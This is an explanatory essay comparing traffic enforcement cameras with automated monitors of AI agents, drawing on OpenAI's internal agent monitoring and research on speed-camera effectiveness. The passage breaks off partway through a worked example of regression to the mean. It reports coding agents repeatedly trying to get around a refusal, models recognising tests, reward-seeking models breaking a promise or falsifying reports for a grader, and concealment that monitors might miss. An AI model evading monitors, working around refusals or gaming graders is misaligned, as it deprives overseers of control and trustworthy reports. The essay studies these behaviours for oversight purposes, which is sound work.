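# Lessons from traffic enforcement cameras for automated monitoring of AI agents

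## How traffic cameras and AI agent monitors work

A traffic enforcement camera automatically records a traffic violation and identifies the vehicle, so that a penalty can follow without a police stop. The Dutch company Gatso introduced a device for measuring the speed of passing objects in 1958 and the first automated red-light camera in the mid-1960s, according to *Traffic Enforcement Cameras* (Issitt, 2022). The United States began using photo radar in the late 1980s, at first mostly to help police officers, and several states began automated enforcement in the 1990s. By 2016, about 437 American communities had red-light cameras and about 140 had speed cameras. Researchers have had decades to measure how these programmes affect speeds, crashes and drivers' habits.

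An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. For example, an agent fixing a software bug may open files, edit them, run tests and try again, for minutes or days, often without a person approving each step. At a large company, agents produce far more work than the staff can read, so companies have begun to use monitors. A monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that reviews what an agent does and flags or blocks violations. A violation is an act that breaks a rule, such as a speed limit or a limit on which files an agent may open. A flag is a camera's or monitor's report of a possible violation, before anyone has confirmed it.

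Traffic cameras and AI agent monitors both use machines to watch because people cannot watch enough, and people review only the cases the machine picks out. This similarity gives some reason to think that the long record of traffic cameras can inform the use of agent monitors, which have a much shorter record. How much it can inform their use depends on how closely the components of the two systems correspond.

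### From the roadside to the penalty notice

A camera programme starts with the choice of a site. The standard American reference is the *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023), which the Federal Highway Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote for state and local governments. The guide advises planners to first assess where speeding causes harm, then use cameras where the crashes would not be dealt with more effectively by other measures, such as police enforcement, signs, public outreach and roadside displays that show drivers their own speed. The motive must be safety, not revenue.

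Many programmes begin around schools and road works. Seattle tried cameras in mobile vans in school zones in 2009, launched a fixed programme with eight cameras at four schools in 2012, and added five schools in 2014 and four in 2015. Pennsylvania started a pilot in active work zones in 2020. New York City, which also began with school zones, made geographic balance one of its criteria for choosing sites, so that enforcement would not fall too heavily on certain neighbourhoods. Each of these programmes monitors a small, selected part of the road network, so its coverage, meaning the share of all activity that the cameras observe, is low by design.

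In the United States, state law has to permit traffic cameras before they can be used to issue fines, and in 2016 thirteen states prohibited speed cameras at least in part. The operator sets an enforcement threshold, the speed at which the system starts to record violations, which is often somewhat above the posted limit. Many programmes also put up signs ahead of the camera and begin with a warning period, during which drivers receive notices but no penalty.

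The equipment measures something about each passing vehicle, such as its speed, and takes photographs or video when the measurement crosses the threshold. A slide presentation on the Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera (SSC) Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023) lists radar, lidar (which uses laser light) and sensors in the roadway as ways to measure speed. The system then sends the evidence to an office for processing.

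Identification starts with software that reads the number plate in the picture. The operator then looks up the plate in the vehicle register to find the registered owner, who may not have been driving. Some jurisdictions hold the owner liable anyway, while others penalise the driver and so also need a picture of the driver's face.

A trained reviewer, in many programmes a police officer or technician, then checks whether the plate in the image is legible, whether the make of car matches the register, and whether another vehicle in the frame could have set off the sensor. Cases that fail these checks go no further. For the rest, the office posts the owner a notice stating the time, place and alleged violation. The owner can pay, challenge the notice or, in some places, name another person as the driver. The notice may arrive days or weeks after the event, and the driver may have passed the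 same camera many more times by then.

### What each type of camera measures

A fixed speed camera measures a vehicle's speed as it passes one spot. Radar calculates the speed from the change in frequency between the radio wave the device sends and the echo that returns. Lidar times the return of laser pulses. Road sensors time the vehicle over a known distance. If two sensors are two metres apart, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 0.144 seconds to get from one to the other, and a car at 60 km/h takes 0.120 seconds. The case against a driver can therefore depend on a difference of 0.024 seconds, which is acceptable because anyone can test the device against a vehicle whose speed is already known.

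Mobile speed cameras take the same kind of measurement from a van or trailer that an operator moves between sites, so drivers find it harder to learn where the cameras are.

An average-speed camera system, which American engineers call point-to-point enforcement, times cars over a longer stretch of road. One camera records the plate and the time at the start of the stretch, and another does the same at the end. If the cameras are 3 km apart and the limit is 80 km/h, a driver who keeps to the limit needs at least 135 seconds. A driver who takes 120 seconds has averaged 90 km/h and must have exceeded the limit between the cameras, so slowing down only at the cameras does little to avoid detection.

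A red-light camera uses the state of the traffic signal and the position of each vehicle to record any that enter the junction after the light has turned red. It doesn't need to measure speed. Operators usually want two photographs, one with the car still behind the stop line and one with it in the junction, because a driver who entered on yellow and is still clearing the junction when the light turns red has not run the light.

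Phone-detection cameras photograph the inside of the car through the windscreen, and image-recognition software picks out the pictures in which the driver seems to be holding a phone. Unlike other traffic cameras, they don't apply a threshold in kilometres per hour or seconds. The software estimates how likely it is that an object in a hand is a phone, and a person has to check the picture to be sure that it isn't, for example, a wallet. These are the traffic cameras most similar to an AI monitor, which also has to classify what it receives.

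### What an AI monitor reads

In March 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its own employees use. Unusually, the account includes figures from daily work, not only from a laboratory test. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains that these agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some of the company's systems, inspect the documentation and code behind its safeguards, and in some cases try to alter those safeguards. Few motorists, by contrast, could read or edit a speed camera's software.

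A monitor reviews a trajectory, the full record of what an agent was told, wrote and did during one run. OpenAI's monitor was an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It received the whole conversation, including the user's and developer's instructions, the agent's replies, and each tool call and its output. It also received the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action.

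A simpler monitor could read only the agent's actions, but an action often looks the same whether or not it is legitimate. An agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up as its user asked or destroying something it had no permission to touch, and the explanation is often in its written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that built a set of tests for such monitoring, found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed those that had only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

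Unlike a speed camera, which does not depend on the driver's account of the journey, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on text that may not reveal misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile. Changes in how developers train models could make the reasoning less informative.

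### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

A monitor can check an AI agent's action before or after it takes effect. With blocking, the agent proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the monitor allows it. With later review, the agent acts freely and the monitor checks the record afterwards. Traffic cameras are used only for later review. The camera photographs a speeding car, the car drives on, and an office reviews the photograph afterwards. The closest thing to blocking on the road would be a limiter in the vehicle that prevents it from exceeding the speed limit.

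Blocking protects better than later review when an act would be hard to undo, but the check has to be quick because the agent waits for it at every step, and a mistaken block interrupts legitimate work. The check can also use only what has happened so far. Later review can cover the entire run and use a slower, more capable model, but any harm has already happened by then.

OpenAI's March system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerted staff if something looked wrong. That is very fast compared with a penalty notice sent by post, but rather slow for an agent that can run hundreds of commands in that time. OpenAI said that a shorter delay would make the system more valuable for security and might eventually allow checks before actions take place.

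OpenAI also uses a separate system, Auto-Review, that can block an action before the agent carries it out. According to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI requires Auto-Review for all internal use of its coding agent Codex. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers of protection, alongside model training and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach.

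### Severity, human review and what follows

When the March system found something suspicious, it assigned the case a category and a level of severity. Many jurisdictions similarly scale speeding fines, so that driving 30 km/h over the limit brings a larger fine than driving 10 km/h over. A traffic office can determine severity directly from the measured speed, whereas OpenAI's monitor has to estimate it from the text of the trajectory. That estimate determines how quickly a person responds. Only the highest level pages the company's security team immediately, as Zorz noted in October 2026.

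In the March account, a safety oversight team and the team that investigates security incidents reviewed the escalated cases. People saw only the interactions that the monitor had picked out. OpenAI presented this as a privacy protection, since it limits how much of their colleagues' work reviewers have to read. Camera programmes can make a similar argument when they keep images only of vehicles that broke the speed limit.

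Staff investigate, and if they confirm a problem, they change the agent's instructions, its access, or another safeguard rather than impose anything like a fine. In one case, an agent was refused access and tried several times to get around the refusal before settling on an approach within the rules. OpenAI's staff concluded that the wording of the developer's instructions had encouraged these attempts, and rewrote the instructions. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The comparable response on the road would be to redesign the junction without ticketing the driver.

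### Five months of figures

By March 2026 the system had run for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming, in which an agent persistently and secretly pursues an aim its users do not share.

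Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, the monitor each day read more than 65,000 trajectories and produced six or seven moderate alerts. A small team can properly investigate seven cases a day but could not have read all 65,000 trajectories, so almost everything people at the company learn about misconduct by its agents depends on the monitor's first reading.

The misconduct that did turn up came mostly from agents trying too hard to complete their tasks. Tarre reported that they could be too willing to work around restrictions to reach the user's goal, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. OpenAI had found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. If that is right, the typical violation is like that of a delivery driver who speeds to keep to a schedule.

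The monitor found no cases at the top level, but it may have missed some. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and it found further cases that employees had missed. This is encouraging, though employees report only what they notice, and a well-concealed act would escape them too. In a separate test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the monitor achieved a perfect score, but OpenAI conceded that the test was in several ways easier than real work. The company also said that it could not yet measure with confidence how many violations the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The figures therefore suggest that serious misconduct of a recognisable kind was rare, but they give no information about misconduct that the monitor could not recognise. When real violations are this scarce, flagging innocent cases also becomes a problem.

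OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the rest mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. Outside evaluators who examined the company's monitoring in the summer of 2026 estimated that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, and between 75% and 94% of traffic from agents running on the strongest models (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than the share of a road network that any camera programme tries to cover.

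### How the system changed after March 2026

The design has since moved away from relying only on later review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways when staff tried it out. Tests before its release had not revealed this behavior, and the company suspended access to the model. Part of the problem was that some controls considered only one action at a time. Such controls block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones, but over a long run each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved.

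OpenAI's remedy was a monitor that follows the agent's whole trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and either stops the work or, if the alarm was false, lets it continue. This approach falls between blocking actions and reviewing them later, since it may come too late to stop the step that raised the alarm but can prevent the next one. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI said the first version was deliberately cautious, and it has kept tuning the system to reduce needless interruptions.

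OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring in place by the end of October. The lowest consists of activation probes, small detectors that work on the numerical values inside a model as it runs rather than on the text it writes. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation, followed by a human response. The likely advantage is efficiency, since checks that use little computing power can run on a great deal of traffic, and more demanding ones only on the few cases that look suspicious. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it.

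These evaluations serve the same purpose as calibrating a speed camera, but they do it less well. A technician can drive past a radar unit at a known 60 km/h and check whether it reads 60. Speed is a physical quantity, and the law sets the limit in the same units. A monitor usually has to judge whether an act was authorised, which no instrument can measure. The answer depends on what the user asked for, what the company's rules allow and how a reasonable person would interpret the two together, and careful human reviewers may disagree about it. Red-light and average-speed cameras also detect things that can be physically measured. Phone detection is partly a matter of judgement, like an AI monitor's task, although whether a driver is holding a phone is a much narrower question than whether an agent exceeded its instructions.

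The table pairs the parts of the two systems, with OpenAI's monitoring as the example on the AI side.

| Part | Traffic camera | AI agent monitor | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A few sites, chosen for safety need | Nearly all agent runs in standard internal set-ups | No |
| Sensing | Usually measures a physical quantity, such as speed or time | Reads actions and written reasoning, and judges whether an act was authorised | No |
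| Identification | Plate number leads to the registered owner | Company records link the run to an agent and a user | In part |
| Severity | Follows from the measurement, such as km/h over the limit | An AI model's estimate | In part |
| Timing | Always after the act | After the run, during it or before an action | In part |
| Human check | A reviewer confirms the images before a notice goes out | Staff investigate the runs that the monitor flags | Yes |
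| Notice | Letter to the vehicle's owner | Alert to company staff, and in some cases to the user | No |
| What follows | A fine, which the recipient can pay or challenge | An investigation, then changes to instructions, access or safeguards | No |

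## Who takes the driver's place when the watched party is an AI agent

Comparing equipment and procedures cannot show whether monitors will have the same effects as cameras, because that depends on why cameras had those effects. Any lesson from traffic cameras assumes that the mechanism through which they affected drivers is also present with AI agents, so monitors should affect agents in the same way. Traffic research can show what happened to drivers and may also show why. Whether the same mechanism is present with agents depends on who is compared with the driver.

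The driver who chooses the speed also pays the ticket and remembers it. With an AI agent, these roles are split among different parties. The model chooses the actions, training shaped its tendencies, and a company or its customer bears the consequences if something goes wrong. If cameras work because drivers dislike fines, the same mechanism can't work on the model, which has no money, but it may work on the company.

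### Why a ticket changes how people drive

Drivers may slow down for at least four reasons. They may weigh the expected penalty, which is roughly the chance of a ticket multiplied by the fine. They may learn from a ticket that enforcement is stricter than they had thought. They may get into the habit of driving more slowly, or they may copy the cars around them.

Researchers can rarely separate these, but Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, came close. They used speed-camera records from Říčany, a town outside Prague, that tracked more than a million cars over several years, including cars that weren't speeding. The system ticketed any car more than 14 km/h over the limit, so they could compare cars just above and just below that threshold. After a ticket, the share of a car's rides above the limit fell from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket fell by 70%,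 and speeding had not increased again two years later.

Earlier tickets did not raise later fines in Říčany, so a fully informed driver would have had no reason to slow down after receiving one. Ticketed drivers slowed down anyway, so they had evidently learned something, though the lesson was fairly crude. They slowed to just below the speed limit, although they could have driven several km/h faster without getting a ticket. An $85 fine had little more effect on average than a $40 fine. Habit may have helped to keep speeds down, but Dušek and Traxler attribute the slowdown to learning.

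They also found that cars travelling behind a ticketed car slowed down, partly because the slower car was in the way. Imitation may also contribute. In *Some contagion models of speeding*, Connolly and Åberg proposed that drivers compare their speed with that of nearby drivers, which can make a small change in behaviour spread.

### The model during a run

The model is the obvious counterpart of the driver because it chooses the actions. If its instructions or files mention a monitor, it may behave differently. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

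Unlike a driver, an AI model pays no fines and has no licence to lose. A developer can end its session, but whether the model acts to avoid that depends on its training. The expected penalty can therefore deter a model as it does a driver only if training has given the model a similar tendency to avoid penalties.

Within a run, an agent can learn from experience as a driver does. It can take a refusal into account in its next step, as one of OpenAI's coding agents eventually did. But the next run often starts with no memory of the refusal. Unless the developer stores a record of it for later runs or uses it in training, the refusal has no lasting effect like that of a ticket on the Czech driver, who was still driving more slowly two years later.

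A model has something like habits, but they come from training, and a run does not change them. Agents can imitate one another only when they work together and read one another's output.

### The training process

Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a developer lets a monitor's flags lower the score, the monitor becomes part of the grader and shapes the next model. The model then learns from experience, as a single driver does after a ticket, but the effect is stronger because a training penalty can change every copy of the model. Like a habit, the change also lasts.

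Training may teach a model traits that its developer did not intend. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success, by replacing reproduction with reward. In a simple simulation, reward depended only on an action's quality, but a second trait was set to correlate with quality. The second trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread. If agents that conceal their shortcuts pass a monitor more often than agents that take them openly, training could therefore spread concealment without anyone intending to reward it.

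Training can also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

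The researchers told them apart by changing what the model learned about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and a developer, or a community of users, that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how far the model follows the grader rather than the developer or users. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only that the grader rewards a certain style of code might reasonably infer that users like it too.

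The researchers started with questions of style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

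The next experiments tested honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

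To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version, as one would expect if the method measures what it should.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The run did not include safety training, so the percentages are not estimates for any released product. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, but their documents described graders used in training, so it is plausible but untested that their findings apply to monitors.

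Even so, the result partly restores expected penalty as a way to influence an agent's behaviour. The late snapshot responded strongly to a belief about what the grader rewards, much as a driver responds to a belief about fines, and it acquired that belief from documents alone. But such good behaviour may last only where the model expects a grader to reward it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only update a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what earns reward and leave its underlying preferences unchanged.

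### The people and firms behind the agent

The people and firms that build, deploy and instruct agents are the closest match to drivers. They can pay fines, remember past trouble and plan ahead. An employee whose agent sets off an alert may write more careful instructions next time, and colleagues may copy them. All four mechanisms can apply to these people and firms, with a firm's standard procedures taking the place of a driver's habits. How the law divides liability among them is a separate question.

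A firm may still respond to a fine differently from a motorist. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, a rise from about 80 a week to about 145. The fines came to $957,008, or roughly $115 each. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200, which probably explains much of the increase. But the figures show no sign of anything like the 70% fall in repeat offences that followed a much smaller fine in Říčany. A company that earns money from every ride may simply treat parking tickets as a running cost.

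Authorities can also sanction every copy of an AI driver at once, which they could not do with all the humans who drive badly through roadworks. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

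### Copies that fail together

AAA Foundation (2026) combined focus groups with a national survey of American drivers and found distinct groups with different attitudes to speeding and to measures against it. A camera programme will influence some of these drivers more than others, so its overall effect is an average of their responses.

Copies of one AI model have far more in common than human drivers do. In Austin, Texas, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations were for stopping in tow-away zones, according to The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. This looks more like one software fault than 64 separate lapses.

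In experiments, AI agents running on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two such agents failed together on 36.3% of their missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been unrelated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between agents' forecasting errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It was 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models.

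A standard formula converts such figures into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, that number is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). It is about 1.4 for ten agents on the same model and about 2.2 for ten agents on different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, so ten people are equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent forecasters.

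Shared software only partly explains why models fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributed most of the joint failures in its tests to cases that were difficult for every model, and the rest to something specific to each model. Roads have difficult cases too, such as a junction where nearly every driver makes a mistake because a sign is badly placed.

One confirmed violation by an agent can be much more informative than one speeding ticket, since it may show what thousands of other runs would do in the same situation. Enforcement should also have more all-or-nothing effects than it does on the road, because a correction may remove a violation from nearly every copy of the agent or from hardly any. Copies do not behave identically, because their instructions differ and model output is partly random, but gradual improvement across a varied population of drivers is still a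 poor guide to how they will respond.

### Rebuilding the driver

A city can fine drivers, educate them or redesign the road, while a developer can also alter the agent itself. Austin allows a rare comparison of the two approaches because the same school bus cameras record both human drivers and Waymo's cars when they illegally pass a stopped bus.

The school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. A district official told School Transportation News that violations then fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, and that there were fewer repeat offenders. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed, but one would expect this kind of partial improvement from a varied population of drivers.

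Waymo installed a software update on 17 November 2025 to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, and believed that they now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district had recorded 23 violations by Waymo cars, and they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*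 (2026).

If Waymo is right, something eventually fixed the fault, and it worked more completely than fines do on people. But the first repair reached the whole fleet without removing the fault, and much of the evidence for that came from the bus cameras. Developers who retrain an agent after a flag also need to keep the monitor running, because the retraining may not remove the fault.

### When the monitor resembles the agent

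An AI monitor may run on the same model as the agent it checks, or on a closely related one, so it may share the agent's weaknesses in a way that a radar unit does not share a driver's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this undermines the usual reason for combining security checks, which is that they are unlikely to fail in the same place at the same time. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

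Using a monitor from another developer should help, but only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models from five families and found that mixing families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot the models shared.

A model can also be too lenient when it checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as changes to software. The models rated an action more favourably when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when it was presented in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

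A fairly easy remedy for this leniency is to have a separate copy of the model read the trajectory in a new conversation. This doesn't help with mistakes that both copies would make. For example, if the agent misreads a permission, a monitor on the same model may well misread it too.

### The car that never speeds

A well-aligned agent, meaning one that reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend, may still need a monitor. By contrast, a city could take down its speed cameras if every car were a self-driving one that always kept to the limit.

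Monitors deter deliberate rule-breaking and also catch mistakes. An agent with no tendency to break rules on purpose does not need deterring, but it can still make mistakes.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car committed a violation by driving past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An AI agent can go wrong in the same way if it asks its user whether a folder is safe to delete and the user mistakenly says yes.

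Monitors can also catch misuse. A self-driving car could take a burglar to a house without breaking any traffic laws. An agent may likewise carry out a series of harmless-looking steps for someone with a criminal purpose and have no way of knowing what the steps are for. A monitor that can compare several sessions has a better chance of noticing the misuse.

It would also be hard to tell whether the agent was well aligned. A car's speed is easy to measure, and a car that keeps to the limit is complying whatever the driver's reason. An agent's reasons matter, though, because a reward-seeking model can look just like an aligned one while it expects a grader to be watching. A developer would need strong evidence of alignment before switching the monitor off, and the monitor's records could supply only part of it.

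Better alignment would still change the monitor's work, because fewer of the real violations it found would be deliberate attempts to get around a rule, and more would be errors, misunderstandings and misuse by people. Deterrence can discourage some of the misuse, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

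## How to tell whether enforcement prevented anything

The harm that enforcement prevents is the difference between the harm that would have happened without it and the harm that did happen. If a junction would have had five crashes next year without a camera and has four with one, the camera prevented one crash. Police records show the four crashes, but the five have to be estimated, and most arguments about whether cameras work are about how to estimate that number. Anyone evaluating an AI monitor has the same problem, because a trajectory records what an agent did, not what it would have done without the monitor.

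### Why tickets and flags don't measure prevention

A ticket records a violation that the camera did not prevent. When New York City installed new speed cameras, recorded violations jumped at first, then fell by 26.5% between the first and second months and were down 47.7% by the fifth, according to figures in Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025). The researchers, writing in Vital City, attribute the fall to drivers learning where the cameras were. Anyone judging the cameras by ticket numbers would have thought they were becoming less useful each month, just as they were starting to change how people drove.

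A low count is ambiguous too. Drivers may have slowed down, the camera may have broken, or more drivers may be covering their number plates, a growing problem in New York.

The number of flags from an AI monitor is just as hard to interpret. It may fall because agents commit fewer violations, because staff have raised the threshold for an alert, or because agents have become better at concealing what they do. It may rise because the company runs more agents. Even a blocked action doesn't prove that the monitor prevented harm, because without the block the agent might have corrected itself or the user might have rejected the result. Counting blocks can also exaggerate the harm prevented. An agent that tries four ways around one restriction produces four blocks, although there was at most one harm to prevent.

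Traffic researchers often measure speed as a proxy for crashes. It is a good proxy because they have studied its relationship to injuries in detail. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) uses a rule, based on about a hundred studies, that the number of injury crashes varies roughly with the square of average speed, and the number of people killed or seriously injured with at least the cube. If average speed falls 10%, from 30 to 27 mph, injury crashes should fall by about 19% (0.9² = 0.81), and deaths and serious injuries by at least 27% (0.9³ = 0.729). AI developers have no comparable rule for converting a 10% fall in flags into an expected fall in harm.

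### What the reviews of speed cameras found

*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a 2010 Cochrane review, covered 35 studies. Compared with control roads, average speeds fell by 1% to 15% and the share of vehicles speeding fell by 14% to 65%. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8% to 49%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%.

The speed figures are more reliable than the crash figures. They compare roads with cameras to roads without, whereas these crash figures compare the same places before and after cameras were installed, so they include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Chance also has little effect on average speed, because it is measured across many vehicles, but it can affect crash counts more because a site may have only a handful of crashes a year.

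Cochrane's reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best and thought them too different to combine into a single estimate. All 28 studies that measured crashes found a reduction. This consistency persuaded the reviewers that cameras are worthwhile, but they declined to say how large the effect is. Five years earlier, Pilkington and Kinra (2005), in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties*, had found only 14 suitable studies. Eight of these had no separate control group, and none was rated "good".

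Others have calculated averages using meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies. *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* (Høye, 2014) estimates the reduction in crashes at about 20%. The College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, which summarises a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports reductions of 19% in crashes overall and 21% in severe or fatal crashes.

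*Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combined 13 studies and found that cameras reduced average speed by 7.57 km/h, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.66 to 10.48. It estimated that 99.5% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. The roads, speed limits and types of camera varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how much a new camera will reduce speed on a particular road.

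A review can include only the studies its authors find. Publication bias occurs when researchers and journals publish striking results more readily than disappointing ones. One sign of it is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, which suggests that small studies with weak results were never published. Høye's 2014 analysis found no sign of publication bias in the speed-camera studies. The review that the College of Policing summarises did not check for it.

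Pilkington and Kinra could not test for publication bias because the studies were too varied. They argued that, in such a heated debate, any published study unfavourable to cameras would have attracted wide publicity. That is plausible, but it doesn't account for results that a road authority never published. Amancio and colleagues left out technical reports and theses to keep the standard of evidence high, but this may also have excluded some unflattering results.

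### Weaker evidence for red-light cameras

The evidence on red-light cameras is less favourable and depends more on method. Cochrane's 2005 review, *'Red-light cameras' cut casualty crashes at junctions with traffic lights*, found ten controlled studies and no randomised trials. The combined results of five studies that made no statistical corrections suggested that cameras cut total crashes by 26%. The one study that corrected for both unusually high crash counts at the chosen sites and effects on nearby junctions found a reduction of 7%, and either result could have been due to chance.

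Corrections sometimes increase the estimated effect. For crashes that injured someone, the fully corrected estimate was a 29% reduction, compared with 20% in a study that made no corrections. This may be because drivers who know a town has cameras also behave better at junctions without them. Using those junctions for comparison makes the cameras' effect look smaller than it is, because crashes fall there too.

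Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, reviewed 38 studies and found that injury crashes fell by 20%. Total crashes fell by only 2%, with a confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 7% rise. Høye (2013), in *Still red light for red light cameras?*, found no statistically clear change in either total or injury crashes. Høye also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be somewhat less favourable than the published ones. Researchers have disagreed even about a single programme, Houston's red-light cameras.

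### Regression to the mean

Road authorities often put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Some of these places are dangerous, and others had more crashes than usual by chance. Crash counts tend to return to a more ordinary level after an unusually bad year, even without any intervention, which is called regression to the mean.

Suppose a city chooses a junction that had 8 crashes last year, when similar junctions averaged 3. The junction is probably worse than average, but probably not as bad as one year's 8 crashes suggest. The usual correction, called the empirical Bayes method, takes a weighted average of the two figures. With a weight of 0.6 on the average for similar sites, the expected count without a camera is

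0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5

If 4 crashes happen in the year after the camera is installed, a simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall from 8 to 4, or 50%. The corrected comparison gives a fall from 5 to 4, or 20%, so the camera prevented about one crash rather than four.

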